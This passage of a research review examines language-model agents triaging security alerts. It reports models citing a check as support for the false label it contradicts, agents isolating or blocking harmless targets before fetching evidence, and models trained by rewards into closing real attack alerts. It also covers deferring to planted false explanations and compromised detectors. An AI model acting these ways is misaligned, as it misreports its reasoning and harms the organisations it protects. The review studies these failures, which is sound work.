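4. It accepts the leading family without calling a language model if the conflict is at most 0.25 and the trust score also favours that family.
5. Otherwise, either a fixed rule or a language model decides. The rule takes the two leading families and chooses the one with the higher trust score if that score exceeds 1. If neither exceeds 1, it abstains.

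Suppose three compromised detectors label a DDoS flow benign and the fourth labels it correctly. The conflict is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, which alone would not trigger further inspection. But the nearest known DDoS flow is at a distance of 2, the nearest benign flow at 6 and all others at 8 or more. The trust score is 6/2 = 3 for DDoS and 2/6 = 0.33 for benign, so the check contradicts the vote and the rule labels the flow DDoS.

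If the isolation forest is the only correct detector, its "anomalous" output supports all five attack families equally, and DDoS may not be one of the two candidates. The rule then abstains, which probably explains most of its errors when three detectors are wrong.

In the language-model version, the prompt gives the detectors' labels and past accuracy, the conflict measure and the trust scores in plain language, and states that agreement between tools is not proof. The table shows accuracy for methods that use the check.

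| Method | One wrong detector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest known flow alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest known flow as a fifth voter, with reliability weighting | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| CAV with Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| CAV with Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |

Both models did much better with the check than without it. But the fixed rule did at least as well as the models when up to two detectors were wrong, and it never repeated a false label. A model did better than the rule only when three detectors were wrong, and the gain was statistically significant only for Qwen in the version where the wrong detectors kept changing. On the 300 flows with honest disagreement, the rule was 99% accurate and Llama was 71% accurate, because Llama called the check inconclusive and abstained on 85 of them.

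In the first row of the table, the nearest known flow always gave the right answer, so ignoring all four detectors would have worked best. This is a problem for any claim about CAV's value. The experiment shows that a perfect check can correct a model when its tools are wrong, but the same result with an imperfect check would be more surprising.

CAV saves computation. It called the language model on 0.7% of normal test flows, 54% of flows when one detector was wrong, and all flows when two or more were wrong.

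### When the check itself is wrong

Zhang made the check less reliable by giving 5–30% of the reference flows a random wrong label. The nearest reference flow then had the correct label only 59–90% of the time.

With at most one of the four detectors wrong, CAV became about as inaccurate as the check, because the check overruled the detectors even when all four were right. Treating the check as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or higher, since the detectors could outvote it. When the check indicated the wrong family, the fixed rule usually abstained, but Qwen repeated the error and was right at most 4% of the time.

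When two or three detectors were wrong, CAV did better than the five-way vote at every noise level. With three wrong, the language-model version scored 52–81%, compared with 7–27% for the vote. Qwen's lead over the fixed rule also grew to 10–11 points.

Neither way of using the check is therefore best in every case, just as no fixed rule about trusting context works in every deployment. A team would need to know how often its detectors fail together and how often the check is wrong. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) describes an agent that learned through training which of two chest X-ray tools to trust for each type of question. Untrained methods had to rely on superficial features of the tools' answers.

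### Evidence cited for the wrong side

An earlier version of CAV gave the model more information but worked less well. It weighted detectors by their estimated reliability and listed the features that had most influenced the XGBoost detector. With this version, the models adopted the false label on 307 of the flows they had to decide. The trust score favoured the true family in all of these cases, yet 88% of the explanations cited the nearest-neighbour check as support for the wrong label. One read "nearest-neighbour check supports Benign over DDoS" when the score favoured DDoS.

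The simpler version reduced such errors to 100, 94 of them by Llama, and 91% of those explanations still cited the check as support for the wrong side. A reviewer who looked only for a mention of independent evidence would have approved most of the wrong verdicts. Automatically comparing the cited score with the verdict would be safer, and the fixed rule in effect already does this.

The added information caused two further problems. Reliability weighting could remove the right answer before the check. When two detectors were persistently wrong in the same way, Dawid–Skene estimation rated them almost perfectly reliable. The system then sent only 58% of flows for a closer look, and the true family was one of the two candidates in only 60% of them. When all detectors' votes counted equally, the system sent every flow, and the true family was a candidate 99.5% of the time.

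The list of influential features also distracted the model. Every kind of attack differs from typical harmless traffic, so the list rarely helped the model tell two attacks apart. When two detectors were persistently wrong, removing the list raised Qwen's accuracy from 77% to 96%.

After a pilot test, Zhang also withheld a summary of the overall probability of each family. When three detectors were wrong, showing the model this summary made it follow them on nearly every flow. The system had calculated the probabilities from the detectors' labels, so the summary repeated their errors while looking like a separate, very high-confidence source. In effect, the model counted the same evidence twice, as a triage agent might with a risk score that already includes the vendor note.

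Clearer wording may prevent some misreadings. Zhang rewrote the fuller version's prompt to state the result as "supports DoS" and had the model repeat the supported family before giving its verdict. Qwen then scored 100% in every condition and Llama 94–100%. But Zhang wrote this prompt after seeing the failures on the test data, so he treats its success as a hypothesis. In the only two cases where a model still followed a false label, Llama repeated the correct family and then overruled it because two detectors agreed with high confidence.

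### Small models and laboratory traffic

The dataset makes the check look more reliable than it would be in a working SOC. Each attack family appeared on a single day, in attacks lasting 20 minutes to 7 hours. Zhang split the flows randomly between training and testing, so a test flow could have a close match from the same attack in the reference data. This probably explains why the nearest known flow was always right.

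A new kind of attack would have no such match, and the experiment didn't include any new attacks. The trust score compares distances, so the closest family always scores at least 1, however far away it is. In the backup-vendor alert, malware that contacts its server every minute might resemble scheduled backups more than any known attack, and the check would then support the false assurance. Attackers can also shape their traffic, which could mislead both the detectors and the check because they use the same features.

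The detector errors were artificial as well. Real detectors seldom all give the same wrong label, although copied threat feeds or a shared faulty update could make them do so. The simulated attacker also did not adapt to the defence, and the reference flows to mislabel were chosen at random. An attacker who chose them deliberately might do more damage with fewer changes.

The results may not hold for stronger models, because all the models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer and ran in a compressed form. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, swapping track records barely affected the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models but reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time. Restating the evidence in an organized record and adding a written rule for weighing it raised the swap's effect to about 65 percentage points in two of those Qwen models. A current commercial model given the detectors' error rates might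 weigh their labels much better than Qwen2.5-7B did. It would still have difficulty when most of the detectors were wrong and it had no other evidence, because the detectors' past accuracy would favour the wrong answer.

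## Simulated alert investigations by language-model agents

In the detector experiments, the models received every label at once. A triage agent has to choose what to look up and when to stop, so it can wrongly close an alert about a real attack even when it has read no misleading note. Its searches may find nothing, or it may misread accurate records or stop too early. Researchers have studied these failures in simulations, where they know which alerts belong to attacks.

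### The missing experiment

The most direct test of over-trust would keep an alert's logs fixed and change only the enrichment text, but no published experiment appears to have done this. Zhang observes that work on triage and investigation agents typically assumes the agents' inputs are correct.

In the closest experiment, from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a model triaged the same simulated alerts with and without background on the people and machines involved, such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status. Without the background, the share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 30% to 21%, while false alarms stayed level. Accurate context therefore kept the model from wrongly closing some alerts about real attacks. Canale did not test false context, so the experiment does not show how the model would treat an outdated note.

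In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, under seven conditions that differed in which logs were available. With only the logs from individual machines, the share of attack actions that the agents documented was just 1.6 percentage points lower than with all the logs. But 35.5% of the actions they had documented with all the logs no longer had enough cited evidence, even though that evidence was still available. Overall accuracy can stay level while many individual verdicts change, so an experiment that keeps the logs fixed should compare verdicts alert by alert.

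*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure for money-laundering alerts that would suit such an experiment. The procedure removes an important piece of evidence the model cited, runs the model again, and checks whether the decision moves in the expected direction. It also makes irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, which should not affect the decision.

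Real data suitable for testing how well an agent investigates alerts is hard to find. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined three public security datasets and judged none of them suitable. One of them, GUIDE, contains 707,108 real incidents from 5,340 organisations. An organisation's past verdicts on alerts from the same detector predicted its verdict on a new alert with 91% accuracy. An agent could therefore score well on such data by copying past verdicts, including mistaken ones.

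### Five methods on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded activity from an enterprise network through a working SIEM. The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day period, 225 of them related to an attack. An agent started with one alert, searched the surrounding logs and alerts, and then closed or escalated the original alert. The agents used five common methods, all with the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from 2025.

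| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Make up to three tool calls, then give a verdict | 40% |
| ReAct | Choose each search after reading the previous result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Run ReAct three times and take the majority verdict | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Investigate, then criticize and revise the verdict | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigate, then write and answer checking questions before revising | 70% |

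The simplest method missed the fewest attacks, while CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most. Many of the misses depended on the method. At least one of the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but only 32 were caught by all five.

Misleading enrichment cannot explain these false closures, because the agents' only background tool matched the SIEM's machine identifiers to host names. They had no reputation scores, ownership notes or threat reports.

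The benchmark is also easier than the results suggest. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than any agent in the study. The agents did not know this pattern in advance, so the test still shows how they handle evidence, but its error rates are weak evidence of how well agents triage alerts in general.

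### Empty searches treated as evidence of safety

ReAct closed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, and 47 of 155 (30.3%) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6% in the same two cases. The other three methods each closed at least 88% of attack alerts when they found no records.

A search can come back empty because it covered the wrong time window or used a name that differs from the one in the logs. Across the five methods, agents closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts without finding any records. Attacks made up 18% of these closures, the same as their share of the whole sample. Finding nothing therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have lowered suspicion.

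The agents closed most harmless alerts anyway, so this mistake had little effect on their overall accuracy. Whether a search returned records changed the closure rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Longer investigations often made triage worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, their escalation counts were similar, with 79 for ReAct and 85 for Direct-Prompt. ReAct's main disadvantage was that it more often ended up with no records.

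The comparison does not prove that empty results caused the closures, because attacks that leave few records may also look less suspicious. In about two thirds of the missed attacks (391 of 602 across the five methods), the investigation did find records, so better searching alone would not have prevented those misses.

Agents using four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records on average before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing is the riskier decision. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

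### Self-review

Asking the agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

Self-Refine's review mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. CoVe's review changed verdicts in both directions about equally often. Only CoVe's review greatly increased false closures, as the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

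In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent retrieved no new records and instead reinterpreted evidence it had already read, with its earlier reasoning still in the input. Self-Refine's low accuracy is consistent with the experiments on false tool results, in which rechecking helped only if the model could access different evidence.

### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among four components. The components share a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite.

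1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs each search and records whether it returned data, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites ledger entries to support it. It treats an empty result as an open question unless something else explains the activity as harmless.
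4. The Adversary, a separate call to the model, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
5. The Judge, another separate call, weighs the verdict and the challenge. It either decides or asks for another round, up to a limit of three, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one.

In one example, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

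On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks. It cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly as much as CoVe.

To see which roles mattered, the researchers removed some of them in a test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack alerts.

| Roles | Attack alerts caught | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
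|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The other roles mainly reduced false alarms, and only removing the Judge produced a statistically significant difference from the full system in overall F1 score. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert, so it reduced false alarms but caught no attack that the Strategist had wanted to close. No GPT-4.1 investigation went to a second round.

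Much of the improvement in catching attacks may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions. Its prompt describes closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and instructs it to try other search terms when a search returns little. The prompt also states that finding no related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that for scans the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. That advice suits a benchmark made up mostly of scans, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The ablation did not separate the effect of these instructions from that of the search and ledger system.

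In a second scenario with other kinds of attack, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a large scan and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

Results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's scores on the 300 alerts, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, caught 61%.

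AIDA's protection against empty searches might not work against a stale vendor note. The Adversary checks whether the evidence in the ledger supports the Strategist's claims, and the note would be in the ledger. Unlike the separate verification step in the code audits, it cannot check the note against anything the Strategist did not retrieve. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding tools for asset roles and maintenance records, which would supply useful context but also introduce this risk.

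### When the agent has only a summary

An agent can also fail when it receives too little context. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) illustrates this with a comparison. They took logs from a web server during a staged attack that included repeated password guessing, and from the same server during a quiet period, and paired each set with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

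In the first version, a model received the alert and a summary of the network logs, with event counts, the most common detector signatures and the busiest addresses. The second version gave the same model a structured workflow:

1. One call to the model chooses up to four prepared database queries. It may write one more, and it also searches the text logs for keywords.
2. A program runs the searches and limits how much they return.
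3. A second call summarizes the results.
4. A third call gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one more round.

Each model ran 100 times on each set of logs. The table gives the verdicts for the attack, in percent.

| Model | Summary only: malicious / uncertain / benign | Workflow: malicious / uncertain / benign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 |
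| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 |

No model identified the attack from the summary, but with the workflow the models identified it in 93% of runs on average. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference almost entirely to the structure around the model. However, the workflow also retrieved log lines that were missing from the summary, such as 286 failed logins for one user. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from those records and how much came from the structure.

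The 0% is less alarming than it sounds because about two thirds of the failures were "uncertain" verdicts, which would send the alert to a human. The paper's table of results shows this, although its text describes the failures as benign verdicts. Only Gemma and Qwen often called the attack benign. Gemma gave that verdict whatever summary it received, so its false closures come more from a fixed bias than from the context.

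The workflow also left many harmless cases unresolved. GPT-5-mini returned an uncertain verdict in all 100 runs on the quiet period, so an analyst would need to review every one. The 100 runs repeated a single case, so they show how consistently each model classified one attack but provide little evidence of how it would classify others.

A weak model that is given the relevant evidence can make the opposite error, failing to recognize false alarms. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with the network recording needed to assess it. GPT-4o-mini caught most of the real attacks but recognized only 32 of 50 false alarms in one dataset and 14 of 30 in another.

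### Tracking competing explanations

Liu and Wang's agents had access to more kinds of enrichment, including change tickets and threat intelligence. Each simulated alert on a web service had one of eight causes, such as password guessing, a misconfigured administration page or an authorized scan. The agents could make ten kinds of lookup, which differed in cost. Threat intelligence was sometimes delayed, and it gave three different attacks the same "malicious" label.

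Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and 72B, chose their own lookups. When they gave a verdict on an incident that needed a response, they called it benign 25% and 37% of the time, respectively. Between 22% and 31% of their citations referred to invalid evidence. The lookups contained no planted false assurances, so the errors came mainly from how the models used incomplete or ambiguous results.

Giving the models a ledger of competing explanations cut missed incidents to 4% and 2%. The ledger starts with equal probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule after each lookup. In one case, three explanations had probabilities of about 33% each. Reading the administration page's configuration raised the correct one to 97%, because the configuration it found would almost never occur under the other two.

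The ledger needs a likelihood for every result under every explanation. Liu and Wang obtained these likelihoods by running all the lookups on practice cases with known causes and counting the results. With these counts and a program that chose the lookups, all three Qwen models tested reached a correct, supported verdict in every case. When the models estimated the likelihoods themselves, they reached one in only 7–38% of cases. A language model's guess is therefore a poor substitute for the missing numbers in the vendor-note calculation.

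In another version, the program also decided when to stop, accepting a verdict only if its probability was at least 80% and a current observation supported it. None of the five models tested in this version labeled an incident benign when it needed a response. But the program completed 92% of cases with no language model, so the models added little.

The practice cases came from the same simulator as the test cases, and most lookups gave predictable results. In a real SOC, practice cases with accurate vendor notes would lead the ledger to treat such notes as reliable, including stale ones.

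### Acting before checking

An agent that can isolate machines or block addresses can do harm by acting too soon. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four of the strongest models at the start of 2026. In each 15-step episode, a simulated attacker sent a deceptive email, used stolen passwords, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. The agent could read logs, emails and alerts, and it could isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts.

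One of the measures was the evidence-gated action rate:

evidence-gated action rate = containment actions taken after fetching trusted evidence about the target / all containment actions

Evidence counts only if it is about the same machine and comes from a trusted source. The table gives the share of actions that the agent took before fetching any evidence that counts.

| Model | Actions taken before fetching trusted evidence | Episodes with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
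|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8% | 45% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.1% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.8% | 65% | 9.0 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets. They took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones.

Agents that checked evidence more often did not act wrongly in fewer episodes. DeepSeek checked before more than half of its actions but still acted wrongly in 65% of episodes. Claude checked less often and acted wrongly in 45%, but it took no action at all in over a third of episodes. An agent counted as having checked if it fetched evidence, whether or not it understood it.

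These errors are the opposite of false closure. Every episode contained a real attack, and the scoring did not penalize an agent for failing to contain it. Agents may have taken some wrong actions because they deferred to unverified warnings, but the measure cannot distinguish those actions from ones caused by a general readiness to act. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. With only 40 episodes per model, small differences in scores are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

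### Attacks lost in a complete pipeline

Canale measured the effect of having a model filter alerts between the detectors and the analysts. The simulated company had 200 employees and 35 kinds of log, and was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Software combined weak signals from many detectors into alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. It could close an alert by calling it benign with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

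One attack can raise several alerts, so closing one of them may not hide the attack. Canale therefore counted an attack as erased only if the model closed every alert about it. In a two-day test, the detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks before the model read anything.

| Triage method | Detected attacks erased | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 of 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
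| Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate further | 9 of 39 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |

The two models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the detected attacks. Measuring only the reduction in alerts would not have revealed the lost attacks.

The background was accurate, and removing it made flash-lite lose more attacks, so inaccurate background does not explain most of these losses. The models cited only events that were in their input, and for real attacks 56–68% of the cited events belonged to the attack. They often had the right records and drew the wrong conclusion. The prompt may have contributed by telling them that suspicious-looking legitimate activity is common, although Canale did not test a version without that sentence. The models lost more attacks when fields that outsiders can write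 to contained false explanations, which is the study's clearest sign that they deferred to unchecked claims.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. Canale measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so the first did no better than if it had always answered 50%.

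Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small Qwen model on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning, which gave these rewards:

| | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send to a human | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to a human earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier example, where one missed attack counted as much as 100 reviews, the threshold was 1%.

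The model closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack absent from its training before reinforcement learning, and 43–86% afterwards across six training runs. The rewards are a plausible cause of this increase, but this has not been proven. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 moves the threshold to 15%, but it reduced these closures in only one of two runs. In another setup, where training covered every kind of attack in the test, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%.

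### Limiting what the model may close

The limits in the last row of the two-day results allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. They recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had erased but added 4.6 false alarms a day. They gave less protection with the small Qwen model, which stated 90% confidence in every answer because all its training examples did.

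Canale then built a complete pipeline that had better detection and sent severe alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision, so only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts containing attack events. Every attack had at least one alert left open, however, because the detectors had also raised alerts about connected people and machines. The gain therefore came largely from limiting the model's authority and having several alerts per attack. In three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 closed every alert for four attacks.

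The pipeline kept 88% of attacks of the types its detection rules were written for, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back when tuning those rules. A cautious model at the end of the pipeline cannot recover an attack that never raised an alert. The simulation also had unusually many attacks, about 49 a day for 200 employees, so a real SOC would have far more harmless alerts for each one caused by an attack.

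A policy based on risk scores protects the alerts that already look most dangerous. If the backup-vendor alert had a risk score of 0.67, matching the 67% chance of an attack calculated from its logs, it would fall below the 0.9 limit. The model could then close the alert by relying on the stale note and reporting 90% confidence.

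## Studies of analysts and deployed triage systems

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Many systems leave the final decision to an analyst, who can stop a model's false verdict from closing an alert. The analyst could open the logs and notice that the vendor note is 14 months old, but checking the reasons in the model's report takes up the time that the report was meant to save.

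### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Liu and Gao cite research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by closing the backup-vendor alert because an agent called it harmless, and an error of omission by overlooking an attack because no detector raised an alert.

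How often people follow wrong advice depends on the person and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with members of the public on an identification task in which both groups received advice from an AI system. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed it (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%), compared with 18.2% of the public (15.0–21.3%). Neither beliefs about AI nor a background in it clearly predicted who would follow the advice. The task was not a security task, and triage is seldom easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often analysts would follow wrong advice.

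Liu and Gao cite one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. An analyst can quickly check a quoted log line against the log, but finding out whether a vendor still rents an address may take as long as investigating the alert from scratch.

Few studies have tested whether reviewers in security work catch a model's errors. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use public sources, calls human oversight the safeguard proposed most often and evaluated least in that field. The only directly relevant evidence in the review is a test in which ten experts judged adversarial threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

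### The phishing-triage trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a much larger experiment. Bono works at Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an agent that reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one malicious or not malicious, and explains its verdict.

The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each triaged 25 emails drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts had found 11 to be malicious. For every email, the analysts had the message text, screenshots, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

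- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The blind group (59) received the emails that the agent had labelled malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
- The aware group (56) received the same order along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

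The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. In each queue, one malicious email carried a "not malicious" verdict and an explanation written for a harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono made sure no detail in the explanation obviously conflicted with the malicious email. One harmless email in each queue carried a false "malicious" verdict.

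The agent's planted verdicts wrongly call an email either safe or dangerous, and the email itself is the raw evidence against them. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The control group received no verdicts from the agent.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control | Aware | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted) | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |
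| Harmless | Not malicious | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 52% | 46% | 0.57 |

The aware group missed 46% of the mislabelled attacks, and the control group missed 17%. The control group caught the mislabelled emails as often as the other malicious ones, so the mislabelled emails were not unusually hard to detect.

Bono gives p-values but no confidence intervals for these rates. With one mislabelled attack per analyst, the percentages correspond to 26 misses among 56 analysts and 9 among 52. The 95% intervals are then roughly 34–59% and 9–30%, and the true difference could be from about 12 to 44 percentage points.

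This trial is probably the source of a claim in the Russian press. Antipov's (2026) SecurityLab article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, opens by stating that analysts who were told "safe" by a neural network missed three times as many attacks as those working without a hint. It cites no source for this claim, but the trial's ratio is 2.7 (95% interval about 1.4 to 5.2). Three is a fair rounding if the claim refers only to attacks that the agent had mislabelled. Across all five malicious emails in the queue, both groups missed about a fifth.

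The agent also changed how the analysts spent their time. The aware group spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. They spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 2.4, but this difference was not significant. The whole queue took about 50 minutes with the agent and 57 without it. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) Bono does not report the time spent on mislabelled attacks, so it is unclear whether the analysts who missed them had looked less carefully.

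### Queue order and deference

In the sorted queues, four of the first five emails were attacks, and the only attack among the remaining 20 was the mislabelled one. An analyst who has just read a dozen harmless emails may stop expecting an attack, even without any advice from an agent. Comparing the blind group with the control group isolates the effect of the order, and comparing the aware group with the blind group isolates the effect of knowing about the agent and having its verdicts and explanations.

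Bono uses the blind group to analyse productivity. Analysts who reviewed only the emails that the agent had labelled malicious found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the other emails, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. He does not report how often the blind group missed the mislabelled attacks, so the order may account for some of the 29-point difference. No group received verdicts without explanations, so it is unclear whether the plausible explanation misled people or the label alone would have done so.

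Some of the deference was reasonable given the scoring. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so calling an email malicious gave a higher expected score when the chance of an attack was above 20%. They had been told that 5% of "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. An analyst therefore needed evidence almost five times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones to overrule such a verdict. Under the 1% threshold from the backup-vendor example, the 5% error rate alone would have justified passing the email on.

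The false warnings had little measurable effect, which resembles the pattern in the code audits. But each group had only about 50 analysts, so a false warning could have raised the error rate by 20 points or more without the trial detecting it. The result suggests, at most, that people also trust assurances more than warnings.

### Whether to review the agent's closures

The product normally closes emails it judges harmless without an analyst reviewing them. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice because analysts who review those emails mostly agree with the agent. However, the aware group caught 54% of the mislabelled attacks, all of which would have been missed if the product had closed the emails automatically.

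If a missed attack costs as much as 100 reviews and an analyst catches 54% of the agent's misses, reviewing the agent's "not malicious" verdicts is worthwhile when more than about 1.9% of them are wrong. Bono says that the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements, meaning that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right and that it catches about 80% of attacks. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in his sample, about 2.7% of its "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong. The review would then be worthwhile, but the margin is small and the calculation ignores the cost of extra false alarms.

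Microsoft has a commercial interest in the trial. Its sales brochure, *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, cites randomized trials as evidence of its agents' value. The paper's abstract reports that analysts were not prone to "rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts" but omits their high miss rate when the agent wrongly called an attack harmless.

### Practitioners' reasons for over-reliance

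The trial measured how often analysts missed the planted attacks but did not record their reasons. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. The interviewees were nine security engineers, seven analysts, six managers or security chiefs, and three members of "red teams", which attack their own organisation to test its defences.

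The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models, rated their impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow that included one. They then argued against their own design and rated five risks supplied by the researchers. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. Listing it may have drawn attention to it, but participants still ranked it above hallucination.

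Most participants attributed over-reliance to people more than to the technology. Their reasons included:

- Analysts with heavy workloads accept the model's output as a shortcut.
- Constant use weakens the habit of checking independently, and growing trust turns into uncritical acceptance.
- Models can give coherent explanations for wrong conclusions.
- Analysts with little expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
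- Sharing a decision with an AI system makes people feel less accountable for it.

A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output themselves. One SOC manager said people might skip a review because the tool has worked so far, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

Many analysts wanted models to include reasoning and sources so that they could check the verdicts. Others doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and a model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a case in which analysts made little use of a deployed explainable-AI tool and it did not improve their accuracy.

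Some participants thought only experts could reliably find a model's mistakes, although others considered models most useful to junior staff. Bono's trial included 44 analysts with less than a year of experience, but he does not report whether they missed more of the mislabelled attacks.

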